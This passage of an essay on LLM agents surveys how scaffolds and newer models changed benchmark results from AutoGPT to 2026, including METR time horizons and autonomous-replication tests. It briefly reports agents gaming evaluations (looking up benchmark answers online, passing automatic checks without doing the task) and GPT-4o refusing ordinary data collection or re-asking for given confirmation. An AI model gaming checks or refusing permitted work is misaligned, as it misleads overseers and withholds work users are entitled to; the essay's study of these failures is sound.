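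Reasoning-trained models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through problems in long written chains of thought, did not show this effect in this test. They were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. They could also do far more in one turn. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could not reliably add more than six numbers, while R1, its reasoning-trained version, could add over 100. GPT-5 reached 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, which under the simple model means about one error in 10,000 steps. The task is very easy, so this result does not mean that GPT-5 could do 2,000 steps of office work.

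Hiding old errors from an agent also causes problems when the errors persist outside the prompt, as Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated in November in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. In Sinha and colleagues' test, the errors existed only in the text. But when an agent saves a wrong value in a file or a database, the value stays there even if the scaffold deletes the mistake from the prompt. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) describes how later steps reuse a faulty table or wrong assumption as if it were correct, so the final result can be consistent and still wrong.

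Pakhomov and colleagues used a benchmark where an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly plan of meals and venues. They exactly restored 319 situations in which an agent had entered a wrong value, changed the history, and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue. They scored the model by the share of the next two or three unfinished entries it got right.

| What the history contained | Entries right |
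|---|---|
| The original record of the mistake | 50% |
| The original record and a note with no useful information | 51% |
| The original record and a note giving the mistake and the correct value | 66% |
| A false record of the agent entering the correct value | 44% |

The last two histories both contained the right value, but the false one led to worse results than leaving the history unchanged, probably because it made the entry look finished. Truthfulness may not explain the whole difference, because the notes came as messages from the user, which may influence a model more than its own earlier actions. The results suggest that a scaffold should keep errors in the history and label them clearly. In ordinary use, however, a scaffold rarely has the correct value and often does not detect that there was an error.

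### Self-correction without outside feedback

AutoGPT prompted the model to criticise itself at every step, on the assumption that a model can find its own mistakes if asked. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption on GPT-4 and three other models in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, then used the review to answer again, and in some runs it repeated the review. In a separate condition, the researchers used the answer key to stop the process as soon as the model was right.

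GPT-4 answered 200 grade-school maths problems (GSM8K), 200 multiple-choice common-sense questions (CommonSenseQA), and 100 questions that require combining facts (HotpotQA). The table shows how often it was right.

| Test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
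| HotpotQA | 49.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% | 59.0% |

Two rounds of self-criticism made GPT-4 worse on all three tests. The drop on CommonSenseQA was only four questions and could be due to chance, but the other models also got worse, and several different review prompts did not change the result. On the maths problems, GPT-3.5 was more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one than the reverse. The researchers concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their reasoning was correct. In terms of the simple model, the reviews introduced more errors than they fixed.

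When the answer key was used to detect errors, the process could not lower GPT-4's score, because it stopped at every right answer. Even so, GPT-4 fixed only four of its nine wrong answers in maths and about a fifth of those on the other two tests. If an agent with a 5% error rate per step repaired its errors at those rates, the length of task it could complete half the time would rise from 14 steps to between 17 and 25. Test questions differ from an agent's actions, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that correcting errors was difficult as well as detecting them.

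Huang and colleagues also found that in some earlier studies, self-correction scaffolds had helped by giving the model better instructions rather than by making it reflect. On a writing task with strict requirements, one study had reported an improvement from 44% to 67%, but its review prompt explained the task better than its first prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller explanation in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% without self-correction and 75.1% with it.

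A scaffold can also supply feedback from outside the model by running tests on code or checking whether a file exists. This could have made GPT-4 agents more reliable in 2023 on tasks that allow such checks, including a lot of programming. It would have helped much less with market research, where no simple program can check whether a report is right.

Later models got better at using feedback. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* examined 31 failed runs of a GPT-4 Turbo agent from late 2023 and a similar number by a newer model. It reported that newer models were much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating failed actions, but still struggled without clear feedback. *ASIWorld* (October 2026) found a similar difference when it tested agents in a simulated survival world. Most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors, often after a lot of trial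 and error, but they were more likely to leave things out when no error message prompted them. Ten of the tested setups completed all three steps of farming, but none cooked more than one basic type of meal.

### Planning in Blocksworld

Some tasks fail because the plan is bad, however reliably the agent carries out the steps. Researchers often test planning with Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks. *PlanBench* (2022), a set of planning tests for language models, includes a version in which the model may move only one block at a time and may not lift a block with another on top of it. The model has to write the whole plan before making any moves.

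*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) tested GPT-4 on 600 block-stacking problems. In one, the orange block had to end up on the red one, but a yellow block was sitting on the orange. GPT-4 correctly put the yellow block aside and then placed the orange block on the red. But it solved only about a third of the problems after seeing one worked example. When the researchers replaced the names of the actions and relations with unrelated words, GPT-4 solved less than 5%. A planner that worked from the rules would have done equally well on both versions, so GPT-4 probably relied heavily on familiar wording.

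The researchers then connected GPT-4 to a program that checked each plan and reported its errors. With up to 15 rounds of this feedback, GPT-4 solved 82% of a sample of 50 ordinary problems, but only 10% of disguised ones. The improvement on the ordinary problems is good evidence for those who expected a lot from scaffolds, because the model hadn't changed. But the checker needs a complete, exact description of the rules, which nobody has for a task like growing a Twitter account. Anyone who does have such a description can use a conventional planning program without GPT-4.

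In 2024, the same group tested OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning-trained model, and found that it needed much less help. Without a checker, it solved about 98% of the ordinary problems and 53% of the disguised ones. Reasoning training had improved planning a lot, but the model still did badly on much longer Blocksworld problems.

### AutoGPT's memory and long prompts

Many people in 2023 thought agents mainly needed better memory. AutoGPT could store its memories in Pinecone, Milvus or Weaviate, which are vector databases that search large collections of embeddings quickly. It also supported Redis, a more general database, and an ordinary JSON file. Later that year the developers removed all four databases and kept the JSON file.

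The developers explained the removal of vector databases as a compatibility problem rather than a failure of long-term memory. Their documentation, AutoGPT's *Memory*, says that work on the memory system had broken support for the databases, and it leaves open whether support might return. According to RogerWoods, in *AutoGPT gives up vector databases, Do we still need them?*, the maintainer Reinier van der Leer had asked other developers in May why AutoGPT needed several storage options. He planned to keep only the local file and try to write a new version for Redis. RogerWoods thought the databases probably weren't worth the cost of running and maintaining them, which fits Xiao's view that they were overkill.

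The file could also hold embeddings, so AutoGPT could still search memories by meaning without the databases. Removing them mainly changed where it stored its memories. The developers did not report an experiment comparing agents with and without long-term memory, so the redesign is weak evidence about whether memory helped. The same documentation warns that loading documents into memory before a run was broken in version 0.4.7 and possibly earlier.

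Even after a perfect search, the model would still have had to use what it found. *Lost in the Middle* (2023) tested this by giving models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varying that document's position. Models did best when the important information was near the beginning or end and worst when it was in the middle, according to the summary in *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024). With 20 documents, GPT-3.5 was right about 76% of the time when the answer was in the first document and 54% when it was in the tenth, slightly below the 56% it scored with no documents. GPT-4 did better overall but had the same weakness.

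AutoGPT put its retrieved memories in a bad place, after the fixed instructions and before the recent messages, so they were often near the middle of the prompt. Its prompts were about as long as the experiment's 20-document prompts, which were roughly 4,000 tokens. Nobody seems to have measured how much this hurt AutoGPT, and the experiment tested finding a fact in a document, which is different from deciding what to do next. But a scaffold could easily have moved the memories closer to the end or included fewer of them, so this was at least partly a scaffold problem.

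Training can reduce a model's tendency to miss information in the middle of a long text. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) describes extra training for Mistral-7B, a small open model, on questions whose answers depended on short passages anywhere in a text of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. The resulting model missed much less in the middle. *HELMET* (2024), which tested other models on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, found that they still generally favoured the most recent text and had trouble recalling facts from the middle and earlier parts. With long inputs, some did worse on facts at the very start than on those in the middle.

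## GPT-4 with the better scaffolds of 2023 and 2024

AutoGPT was a quick first attempt, so its failures don't rule out that the expected jump came later, when people built better scaffolds around the same model. Researchers produced better scaffolds within weeks, and some made GPT-4 far more capable at one kind of task. Gains on broader tests took longer, and by then most researchers had switched to newer models with GPT-4 in their names.

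### Tree of Thoughts

The result that impressed Mowshowitz in 2023 came from the Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) split each solution into three equations. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, the first could be 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. The scaffold prompted GPT-4 for possible next equations, then had it rate three times whether the numbers left by each equation could still make 24, using the labels "sure", "maybe" and "impossible". The scaffold kept the five best candidates and repeated the process.

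This is a conventional search algorithm in which the model both proposes the moves and evaluates them. It helps because a model that writes a solution straight through cannot undo a bad start. GPT-4's ordinary step-by-step attempts succeeded 4% of the time, and about 60% of them had already failed after the first equation. Search raised the success rate to 45% when the scaffold kept one candidate per step, and to 74% when it kept five.

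The search also used far more computation than a single attempt. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts it at roughly 280 model calls per puzzle, four for each of about 70 partial solutions. According to Yao and colleagues, the search cost $0.74 per puzzle. For $0.47, GPT-4 could make 100 separate step-by-step attempts, and at least one was right for 49% of the puzzles. A few lines of code can check whether an equation equals 24, so a much simpler scaffold could have picked out the right attempt. It is therefore fairer to compare the search's 74% with 49% than with 4%, and much of the improvement over 4% came from trying many times.

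The choice of model still made a big difference. GPT-3.5 solved only 19% of the puzzles with nearly the same search. The two models together solved 64% when GPT-4 proposed the equations and GPT-3.5 rated them, but 31% with the roles reversed. The search worked well mainly because GPT-4 proposed good equations.

On 20 small crosswords, search raised the share of correct words from about 16% to 60%, though it completed only four of the puzzles. It helped much less on 100 questions from each of two established tests. GPT-4's score rose from 86% to 90% on grade-school maths and from 82% to 83% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. Yao and colleagues explained that GPT-4 was already good at both, and that its main problem on StrategyQA was missing knowledge, which it can't get by searching through its own ideas.

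### Reflexion

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, March 2023) described a scaffold that gives an agent several attempts at a task and has it write down lessons from each failure. For programming problems, GPT-4 wrote a program and up to six tests for it, and the scaffold ran the tests. If any failed, GPT-4 wrote an explanation of what had gone wrong, which the scaffold added to the prompt for the next attempt.

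| Programming test | GPT-4, one attempt | GPT-4 with Reflexion |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80.1% | 91.0% |
| HumanEval, Rust (50 hardest problems) | 60.0% | 68.0% |
| MBPP, Python | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| MBPP, Rust | 70.9% | 75.4% |
| LeetCode, hard problems (40) | 7.5% | 15.0% |

On HumanEval in Python, Reflexion removed more than half of GPT-4's errors. On the hard LeetCode problems, it raised the number solved from only three to six. On MBPP in Python, the score fell slightly because GPT-4 wrote worse tests. Reflexion stopped as soon as a program passed those tests, and about 16% of the programs that passed were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval.

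Shinn and colleagues also tested the scaffold on the 50 Rust problems with one part removed at a time. GPT-4 alone solved 30. With written reflections but no tests, it solved 26, because it could not tell when a program was already right and kept changing it. With tests but no reflections, it solved 30, and with both it solved 34. The drop and the gain were only four problems each, but the harm from reflection without tests fits what Huang and colleagues found on maths and general knowledge questions.

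On 100 questions that required looking things up on Wikipedia, Reflexion raised GPT-4's score from 39% to 51%, but the scaffold checked each answer against an answer key, which a user would not have, before deciding whether to try again. On the simulated shop WebShop, the agent's reflections were not useful, and the researchers stopped after four rounds because Reflexion was not helping. They concluded that the method does not work on tasks that need a lot of varied exploration.

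### Voyager

Voyager came closer to what people had hoped for from AutoGPT, because it set its own goals and built on what it had already done. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) used the original March 2023 version of GPT-4 to play Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make increasingly advanced tools. Jim Fan, one of the researchers, had regarded AutoGPT as a fun experiment.

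GPT-4 proposed a task that suited the agent's current situation, such as making a stone shovel, and wrote a program to carry it out. The scaffold ran the program and returned any code errors and messages from the game, such as how many more iron ingots the agent needed. A separate call to GPT-4 checked the agent's inventory and surroundings to decide whether the program had completed the task, and suggested a correction if it had not. The scaffold saved successful programs in a library for later programs to use. After four failed rounds, the agent moved on to another task.

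Wang and colleagues compared this with their own version of AutoGPT on the same model. They ran each agent three times, with up to 160 rounds of prompting.

| First tool of each kind | AutoGPT: average rounds | Voyager: average rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Wood | 92 | 6 |
| Stone | 94 | 11 |
| Iron | 135 | 21 |
| Diamond | Never | 102 (one run of three) |

Wang and colleagues then put the agents in a new world and gave them four unfamiliar tasks, such as making a compass, with three attempts at each. AutoGPT failed all 12 attempts and Voyager succeeded in all 12. Voyager still succeeded in 11 attempts without its library, though it took longer, so the library was not the main reason for the difference. With the library, AutoGPT succeeded in four. AutoGPT already received the game's messages and the code errors, so much of the remaining difference probably came from Voyager's separate check for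 success. Removing that check from Voyager reduced the number of different items it found by 73%.

Voyager is some of the best evidence for the optimists of spring 2023. It appeared less than two months after AutoGPT's release and used the same model, and the improvement was very large. But the comparison used a version of AutoGPT that Voyager's developers had adapted to Minecraft, a game it was not designed for. Minecraft also makes it unusually easy to check whether a task succeeded, since an agent that has made a compass has one in its inventory. The scaffold also gave GPT-4 ready-made commands for moving and mining, and a complete text description of the agent's health, position and surroundings, while an agent doing market research has nothing comparable.

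The choice of model also mattered, since Voyager found 5.7 times as many different items with GPT-4 writing the programs as with GPT-3.5. Even GPT-4 sometimes proposed making a copper sword, which did not exist in the game, or tried to burn cobblestone as fuel.

### Later systems on GAIA

GAIA's questions are more varied, and there is no inventory to show whether an answer is right. *MMAC-Copilot* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) collects scores on GAIA's private test set of about 300 questions. AutoGPT scored 5.0% there, close to its 4.7% on all 466 questions.

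| System | Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 | 9.7% | 1.9% | 0% | 4.0% |
| AutoGPT | GPT-4 | 15.1% | 0.6% | 0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo alone | GPT-4 Turbo | 9.7% | 6.9% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Chamomile | GPT-4, version unclear | 16.1% | 17.6% | 2.1% | 14.7% |
| FRIDAY, no learned tools | GPT-4 Turbo | 36.6% | 17.6% | 6.1% | 21.6% |
| FRIDAY | GPT-4 Turbo | 40.9% | 20.1% | 6.1% | 24.3% |
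| MMAC-Copilot | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4 with vision, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45.2% | 20.8% | 6.1% | 25.9% |

GPT-4's score with scaffolds rose fivefold in a few months, but the models also changed, so the scaffolds may not account for all of the gain. AutoGPT's score comes from the older GPT-4. FRIDAY, from *OS-Copilot* (Wu, Han and colleagues, 2024), used the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, and MMAC-Copilot added two models that could process images and video, one of them from Google. Song and colleagues list GPT-4 as Chamomile's model, but the reference they give for the system leads to a tool for making audio plugins, so the version is hard to confirm.

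FRIDAY's main model is GPT-4 Turbo, so the most useful comparison is with GPT-4 Turbo alone. The percentages correspond to 73 correct answers for FRIDAY and 20 for GPT-4 Turbo, a gain of 53 questions. AutoGPT's gain over GPT-4 on this test set was three questions.

FRIDAY divided a request into subtasks and looked for a stored tool that suited each one. If it found none, it wrote a new program. The scaffold ran the program, and the model used the result and information about the state of the computer to judge whether the subtask was complete. The model could try up to three times. Before the test, FRIDAY had practised on GAIA's public questions and saved nine tools of its own. These added about eight correct answers, but they may be less useful for work that does not resemble GAIA.

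Wu and colleagues credited FRIDAY's lead over AutoGPT to self-criticism and correction, since both agents had memory and tools and divided up tasks. Their experiment does not isolate this effect, because the agents also used different models and tools. For example, FRIDAY started with a speech-to-text tool, which could have helped with the GAIA questions that come with a sound file. AutoGPT also criticised itself at every step. If FRIDAY's criticism worked better, that may be because it came after the program had run and included the result.

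MMAC-Copilot divided the work among specialised agents, including one that checked a screenshot after each subtask to see whether the subtask had succeeded. It answered only five more questions than FRIDAY, a difference that could easily be chance. Another GPT-4 Turbo system reached 40% on the public questions that spring, which suggests that scaffolds were still improving.

### From retrieval to SWE-agent

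*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) shows more clearly what a scaffold can add. It contains 2,294 real problems from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. Each task gives the model a description of a problem and the project's code, which averages 438,000 lines. The model has to change the code so that the tests for that problem pass without breaking anything else.

The first experiments used no loop. A keyword search selected files that resembled the problem description, and the model wrote its changes in one reply. GPT-4 Turbo solved 1.31% of the problems this way, or about 30. The search was a severe handicap because it missed every relevant file in almost half the tasks, even with room for 27,000 tokens of code. But finding the right files was only part of the difficulty. Jimenez and colleagues also tested the older GPT-4 on a quarter of the tasks, giving it the files that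 the real solution had changed. It solved 1.96% of the problems from before 2023 and none of the later ones.

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) kept GPT-4 Turbo and put it in a loop with commands designed for a language model. The resulting agent solved 286 of the SWE-bench problems, or 12.47%. To find out why, the researchers tested other versions of the agent on SWE-bench Lite, a selection of 300 problems that are more self-contained.

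| GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench Lite | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Keyword search, one reply | 2.7% |
| Loop with an ordinary Linux command line | 11.0% |
| Full SWE-agent | 18.0% |
| SWE-agent without its editing command | 10.3% |
| SWE-agent without the check for code errors | 15.0% |
| SWE-agent without its search commands | 15.7% |
| SWE-agent showing search results one at a time | 12.0% |
| SWE-agent showing whole files | 12.7% |
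| SWE-agent showing 30 lines at a time | 14.3% |
| SWE-agent keeping the full history | 15.0% |
| SWE-agent without a worked example | 16.3% |

A loop with an ordinary command line produced slightly more than half of the total gain. The command line lets an agent search the code, run it and see the results, as GPT-4-simple could in ARC Evals' tests. The special interface added seven percentage points, or 21 problems.

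The editing command was the most important part of the interface. On an ordinary command line, GPT-4 Turbo had to rewrite a whole file or use an awkward search-and-replace tool, and neither displayed the result. SWE-agent let the model replace a range of numbered lines and immediately displayed the new version. If an edit introduced a serious syntax error, SWE-agent rejected it and described the error.

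The search results show how small details can matter. One version resembled the search function in a programmer's editor, with a button for the next result. The model tended to go through every result until it ran out of money or room in its context window, and it did worse than with no special search commands. The final version listed up to 50 results together and suggested a narrower search if there were more.

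SWE-agent also shortened old results. It kept the five most recent in full and reduced each earlier one to a single line, but preserved the record of the agent's plans and actions. Keeping every result in full lowered the score from 18% to 15%, a difference of nine problems. Some of the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance, but the result at least suggests that giving an agent more memory does not always help.

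Yang and colleagues developed the interface by watching the agent fail on sample problems, changing the commands and testing different settings. Mowshowitz had expected this kind of tinkering to work, and it did. The finished interface also worked with Claude 3 Opus, which scored 10.5% on the full benchmark, up from 3.8% with keyword search.

The remaining failures would have been harder to fix this way. The researchers used GPT-4o to sort the unsuccessful runs and attributed 52% to solutions that were wrong or too specific and 23% to a series of failed edits. The agent usually recovered from a bad edit, but its chance of eventually making a successful one fell from 90.5% to 57.2% after a single failure. Successful runs typically took 12 steps, while unsuccessful ones averaged 21, so the researchers doubted that a larger budget would help much.

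In August 2024, OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* reported a SWE-bench score of 19% for GPT-4o with the best post-training and public scaffolds available. It is hard to say how much progress this represents, because the document does not specify which set of problems OpenAI used. The score is much better than SWE-agent's 12.5% on the full set but almost the same as its 18% on the easier one. Post-training also changes a model's weights, so the score does not isolate the effect of scaffolding.

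### Tests of general autonomy

OpenAI also tested GPT-4o on autonomous replication, as ARC Evals had tested earlier agents. One task was to set up an open-source language model on a rented server so that other programs could use it. Another was to build a service that passed requests on to OpenAI's models, which could be useful for fraud. GPT-4o completed none of these tasks in 100 trials, though it completed some steps, such as creating login keys. It also failed all ten trials on a selection of METR's machine-learning tasks.

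The 100 failures are strong evidence that GPT-4o could rarely do such tasks with the tools it had. Ten failures are weaker evidence, since an agent that succeeds a quarter of the time would still fail all ten trials about 6% of the time. OpenAI wrote that it had tried various ways to get the best performance in each risk category, including special training where relevant, so the agents were probably less crude than AutoGPT.

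The runs failed in familiar ways. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o often spent a lot of time on simple mistakes, such as misusing a tool or relying on something it had made up. A few runs passed the automatic check without completing the task. In one, the agent started a web server in the right format, but the server never used the language model it was supposed to provide.

GPT-4o did much better on shorter tests. For 95% of the questions in OpenAI's coding interview for researchers, at least one of its 100 attempts was right. That is a generous measure, but it suggests GPT-4o often had the knowledge to solve individual problems. Longer tasks were still a problem. METR later put GPT-4's time horizon, the length of task it could complete half the time, at only a few minutes of skilled human work.

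### GPT-4o on more modest tasks

GPT-4o agents failed at replication but may still have been useful for ordinary work. *Exploring Autonomous Agents* (Lu, Li and Huo, 2025) tested them on 34 tasks that involved collecting information from websites, analysing data or handling files. It used three popular scaffolds that divide the work between planning, writing code and running that code.

| Scaffold | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
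|---|---|---|
| TaskWeaver | 17 of 34 | 20 of 34 |
| MetaGPT | 16 of 34 | 17 of 34 |
| AutoGen | 13 of 34 | 17 of 34 |

These scores are probably higher than they would be on a random selection of similar tasks, because the researchers excluded tasks that no agent could even partly solve. On the other hand, an answer had to match the expected one exactly, so a correct number inside a sentence could count as a failure.

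Lu and colleagues read the logs of all 104 failed runs, including those with the smaller model, and sorted the causes by phase:

- In planning, agents divided the task badly, repeated steps that had already failed, or made plans that the rest of the system could not carry out.
- In execution, they wrote faulty code, ignored useful tools, or lacked the necessary software or files.
- In the response, they lost track of earlier information, used the wrong format, or ran out of rounds.

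In one run, the agent looked up a column in a table and got an error because the column's name contained an extra space. It tried to retrieve the whole row instead, got an empty result, and kept failing until it reached the limit. Additional rounds helped TaskWeaver a lot between the third and the tenth, but very little after that.

GPT-4o mini, the smaller and cheaper model, did slightly better than GPT-4o with all three scaffolds. In the logs, GPT-4o sometimes stopped to ask for confirmation that the user had already given, or refused to collect data from a website, which partly explains the difference. A scaffold could probably prevent some of these failures by telling the model to continue. Avoiding others, such as assuming that every use of a certain HTML tag on a page marked a function, required a better understanding of the page.

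### Several models called GPT-4

Tree of Thoughts and Voyager used the spring 2023 version of GPT-4. FRIDAY and SWE-agent used GPT-4 Turbo, and OpenAI's later tests used GPT-4o. These models have different weights, so an improvement from one to the next does not come from scaffolding alone. For example, *SWE-agent* compares 47.0% for GPT-4 with 87.7% for SWE-agent on a set of short Python debugging exercises, but the second score comes from GPT-4 Turbo.

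The larger context window was probably as important as the other changes. GPT-4 Turbo could handle 128,000 tokens, 16 times as many as the standard GPT-4 that AutoGPT was built for. Yang and colleagues wrote that their agent could not work within Llama 3's window of about 8,000 tokens, which is almost the same size as standard GPT-4's. Someone who had thought of SWE-agent's interface in April 2023 would therefore have needed the scarce 32,768-token version of GPT-4 or a very different way of managing the history.

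The differences between these models also seem to have been modest for general agent work. METR ran GPT-4o in a simple loop on 86 tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity, research and computer use, and found no significant improvement over GPT-4. This makes it less likely that changes in the model explain most of the gains seen with better scaffolds. But because METR's agent was deliberately simple, the result does not show that the original GPT-4 would have gained as much from those scaffolds.

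The comparisons with a single model still show large gains. SWE-agent solved nearly seven times as many SWE-bench Lite problems as keyword search, and FRIDAY answered more than three times as many GAIA questions as GPT-4 Turbo alone. These ratios are large partly because the starting scores were low. On both tests, the agents failed at least three-quarters of the tasks.

Some gains came quickly. Voyager and Tree of Thoughts appeared within two months of AutoGPT, and SWE-agent and FRIDAY came out within about six months of the model they used. But the fastest and largest gains were on games and puzzles, where the agent could easily check whether a step had worked. Programming offers similar feedback through tests and error messages, and SWE-agent improved results there but left most problems unsolved. None of these studies showed a comparable gain from one scaffold across many kinds of open-ended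 work, as Herd's prediction about "effective intelligence" would require.

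## Newer models in simple loops, 2025 and 2026

The studies of GPT-4 with better scaffolds kept the model roughly the same and changed the program around it. Several groups have since run a series of models in the same simple loop or in similar ones. Scores rose much more with newer models than they had with better scaffolds, although the newer models had often been trained in such loops.

### How METR measures a time horizon

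METR has the longest series of this kind. It reports each model's time horizon, the length of task that an agent built on the model completes half the time. In a post on the method's limits, METR (2026) warned that the time horizon is roughly the amount of human work an AI can replace with a 50% success rate, not how long the AI can work alone. Agents usually finish tasks much faster than people.

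METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt its tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times, or an estimate where METR has no reliable times. METR runs the agent six times on each task, a program grades the results, and reviewers check the runs for cheating.

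Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length. One way to write it is

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the time horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%. For an agent that succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a fifth as long as its horizon, which is typical, *b* is about 0.86. The same agent would complete about 12% of tasks ten times as long as its horizon.

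On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate therefore does not mean that an agent has an even chance on each task. Much of the GPT-5 agent's failure came from tasks it could not do, and a scaffold that only retries would not fix those failures.

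### From a few minutes to a day

In January 2026 METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks. The table gives some of the new estimates in minutes. GPT-4 Turbo is the November 2023 version.

| Model | Released | Original 170 tasks | New set of 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9.2 | 5 |
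| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 |

On the new tasks, the horizon grew about 90-fold in less than three years. Nearly all of the growth came after GPT-4o.

The estimates depend a lot on which tasks METR uses. When it changed the set, GPT-4's estimate fell by a third and GPT-5's rose by more than half. As a result, the estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. The new set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had measured human times for only five of them. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from just under three hours to just over twelve. METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, so its current figures differ somewhat from those in the table.

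By May 2026 this task set was also too easy to measure the best models well, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. That is more than 400 times GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes, but the comparison is rough because the tasks were different.

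It is also unclear whether equal multiples represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them about two. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This makes the first part of the rise after GPT-4 less impressive than it looks, but it doesn't affect the later part, from half an hour to many hours.

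The human times add more uncertainty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reports that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. A factor of 2.3 would matter for judging whether Opus 4.5 could do an eight-hour job, but it is small compared with the gap between Opus 4.5 and GPT-4.

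### METR's scaffolds

METR used more than one scaffold. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* reports that most models in the original series ran in METR's "modular-public" scaffold, with slight changes for OpenAI's o1-preview and o1. METR describes this scaffold as very similar to its later ReAct scaffold, a plain loop.

The other main scaffold, Triframe, is more elaborate than that. Before each action, it calls the model once for strategic advice, several more times to propose actions, and several times again to compare the proposals. It then carries out only the highest-rated one. METR wrote Triframe for o1-preview and later used it for GPT-5, while Opus 4.5 ran in ReAct. METR now tries each new model on a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures before the main test. The series therefore doesn't completely separate progress in the models from changes in scaffolding,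 and some of the growth may come from METR getting better at choosing and adjusting scaffolds.

A direct comparison suggests that the choice of scaffold made little difference for recent models. In February 2026, METR (2026) tested whether its own scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, were limiting models' performance. It measured Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, the programming scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI had each put a lot of work into and optimised for their own models. It then compared the results with those from ReAct and Triframe by repeatedly resampling the data.

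Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its preliminary horizon. Earlier tests with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had not shown a major improvement either.

The transcripts suggest why the commercial scaffolds did not do better. People mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, and GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help, though no user was present. In one run, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan in Claude Code, realised at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR thought that minor changes, such as telling the model not to give up early, could help moderately. METR's result makes a large gain from these two scaffolds unlikely on this kind of task, but the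 test could easily have missed a small one.

### GAIA and SWE-bench with newer models

GAIA, on which AutoGPT with GPT-4 had scored below 5%, allows a similar comparison. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks, including GAIA, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000 in total. Earlier work had tested four or more of these models in the same scaffold on only two of the benchmarks.

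On the leaderboard, GPT-4.1 scored 49.7% on GAIA in a general-purpose scaffold and 50.3% in one designed for online research, a difference of one answer on the 165 public questions. Claude Opus 4 had the highest score in the same listing, 64.8%, which is 24 more correct answers than GPT-4.1's better result.

However, these scaffolds were better than AutoGPT, so the rise from 5% to 50% does not measure improvement in the model alone. GPT-4.1 scored only ten percentage points higher than the GPT-4 Turbo system that reached 40% in May 2024. The scores above 90% listed in 2026 come from newer models in newer scaffolds, so they don't isolate the model's contribution either.

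Some scores may also be too high. Kapoor and colleagues examined logs from other benchmarks and found agents looking up the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data, instead of solving the task. GAIA's public questions are on the same site.

Programming offers a cleaner test. In July 2025 the SWE-agent team released mini-SWE-agent, whose core is about 100 lines of Python. It lacks the editing and search commands that had helped GPT-4 Turbo. The model writes a Linux command, the scaffold runs it and adds the output to the prompt, and this repeats until the model submits its solution. The scaffold keeps the full history in the prompt, without summarizing it or retrieving memories.

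The developers ran successive models in this loop on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that human programmers had checked. The table gives rounded scores from their leaderboard.

| Model in mini-SWE-agent | Released | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
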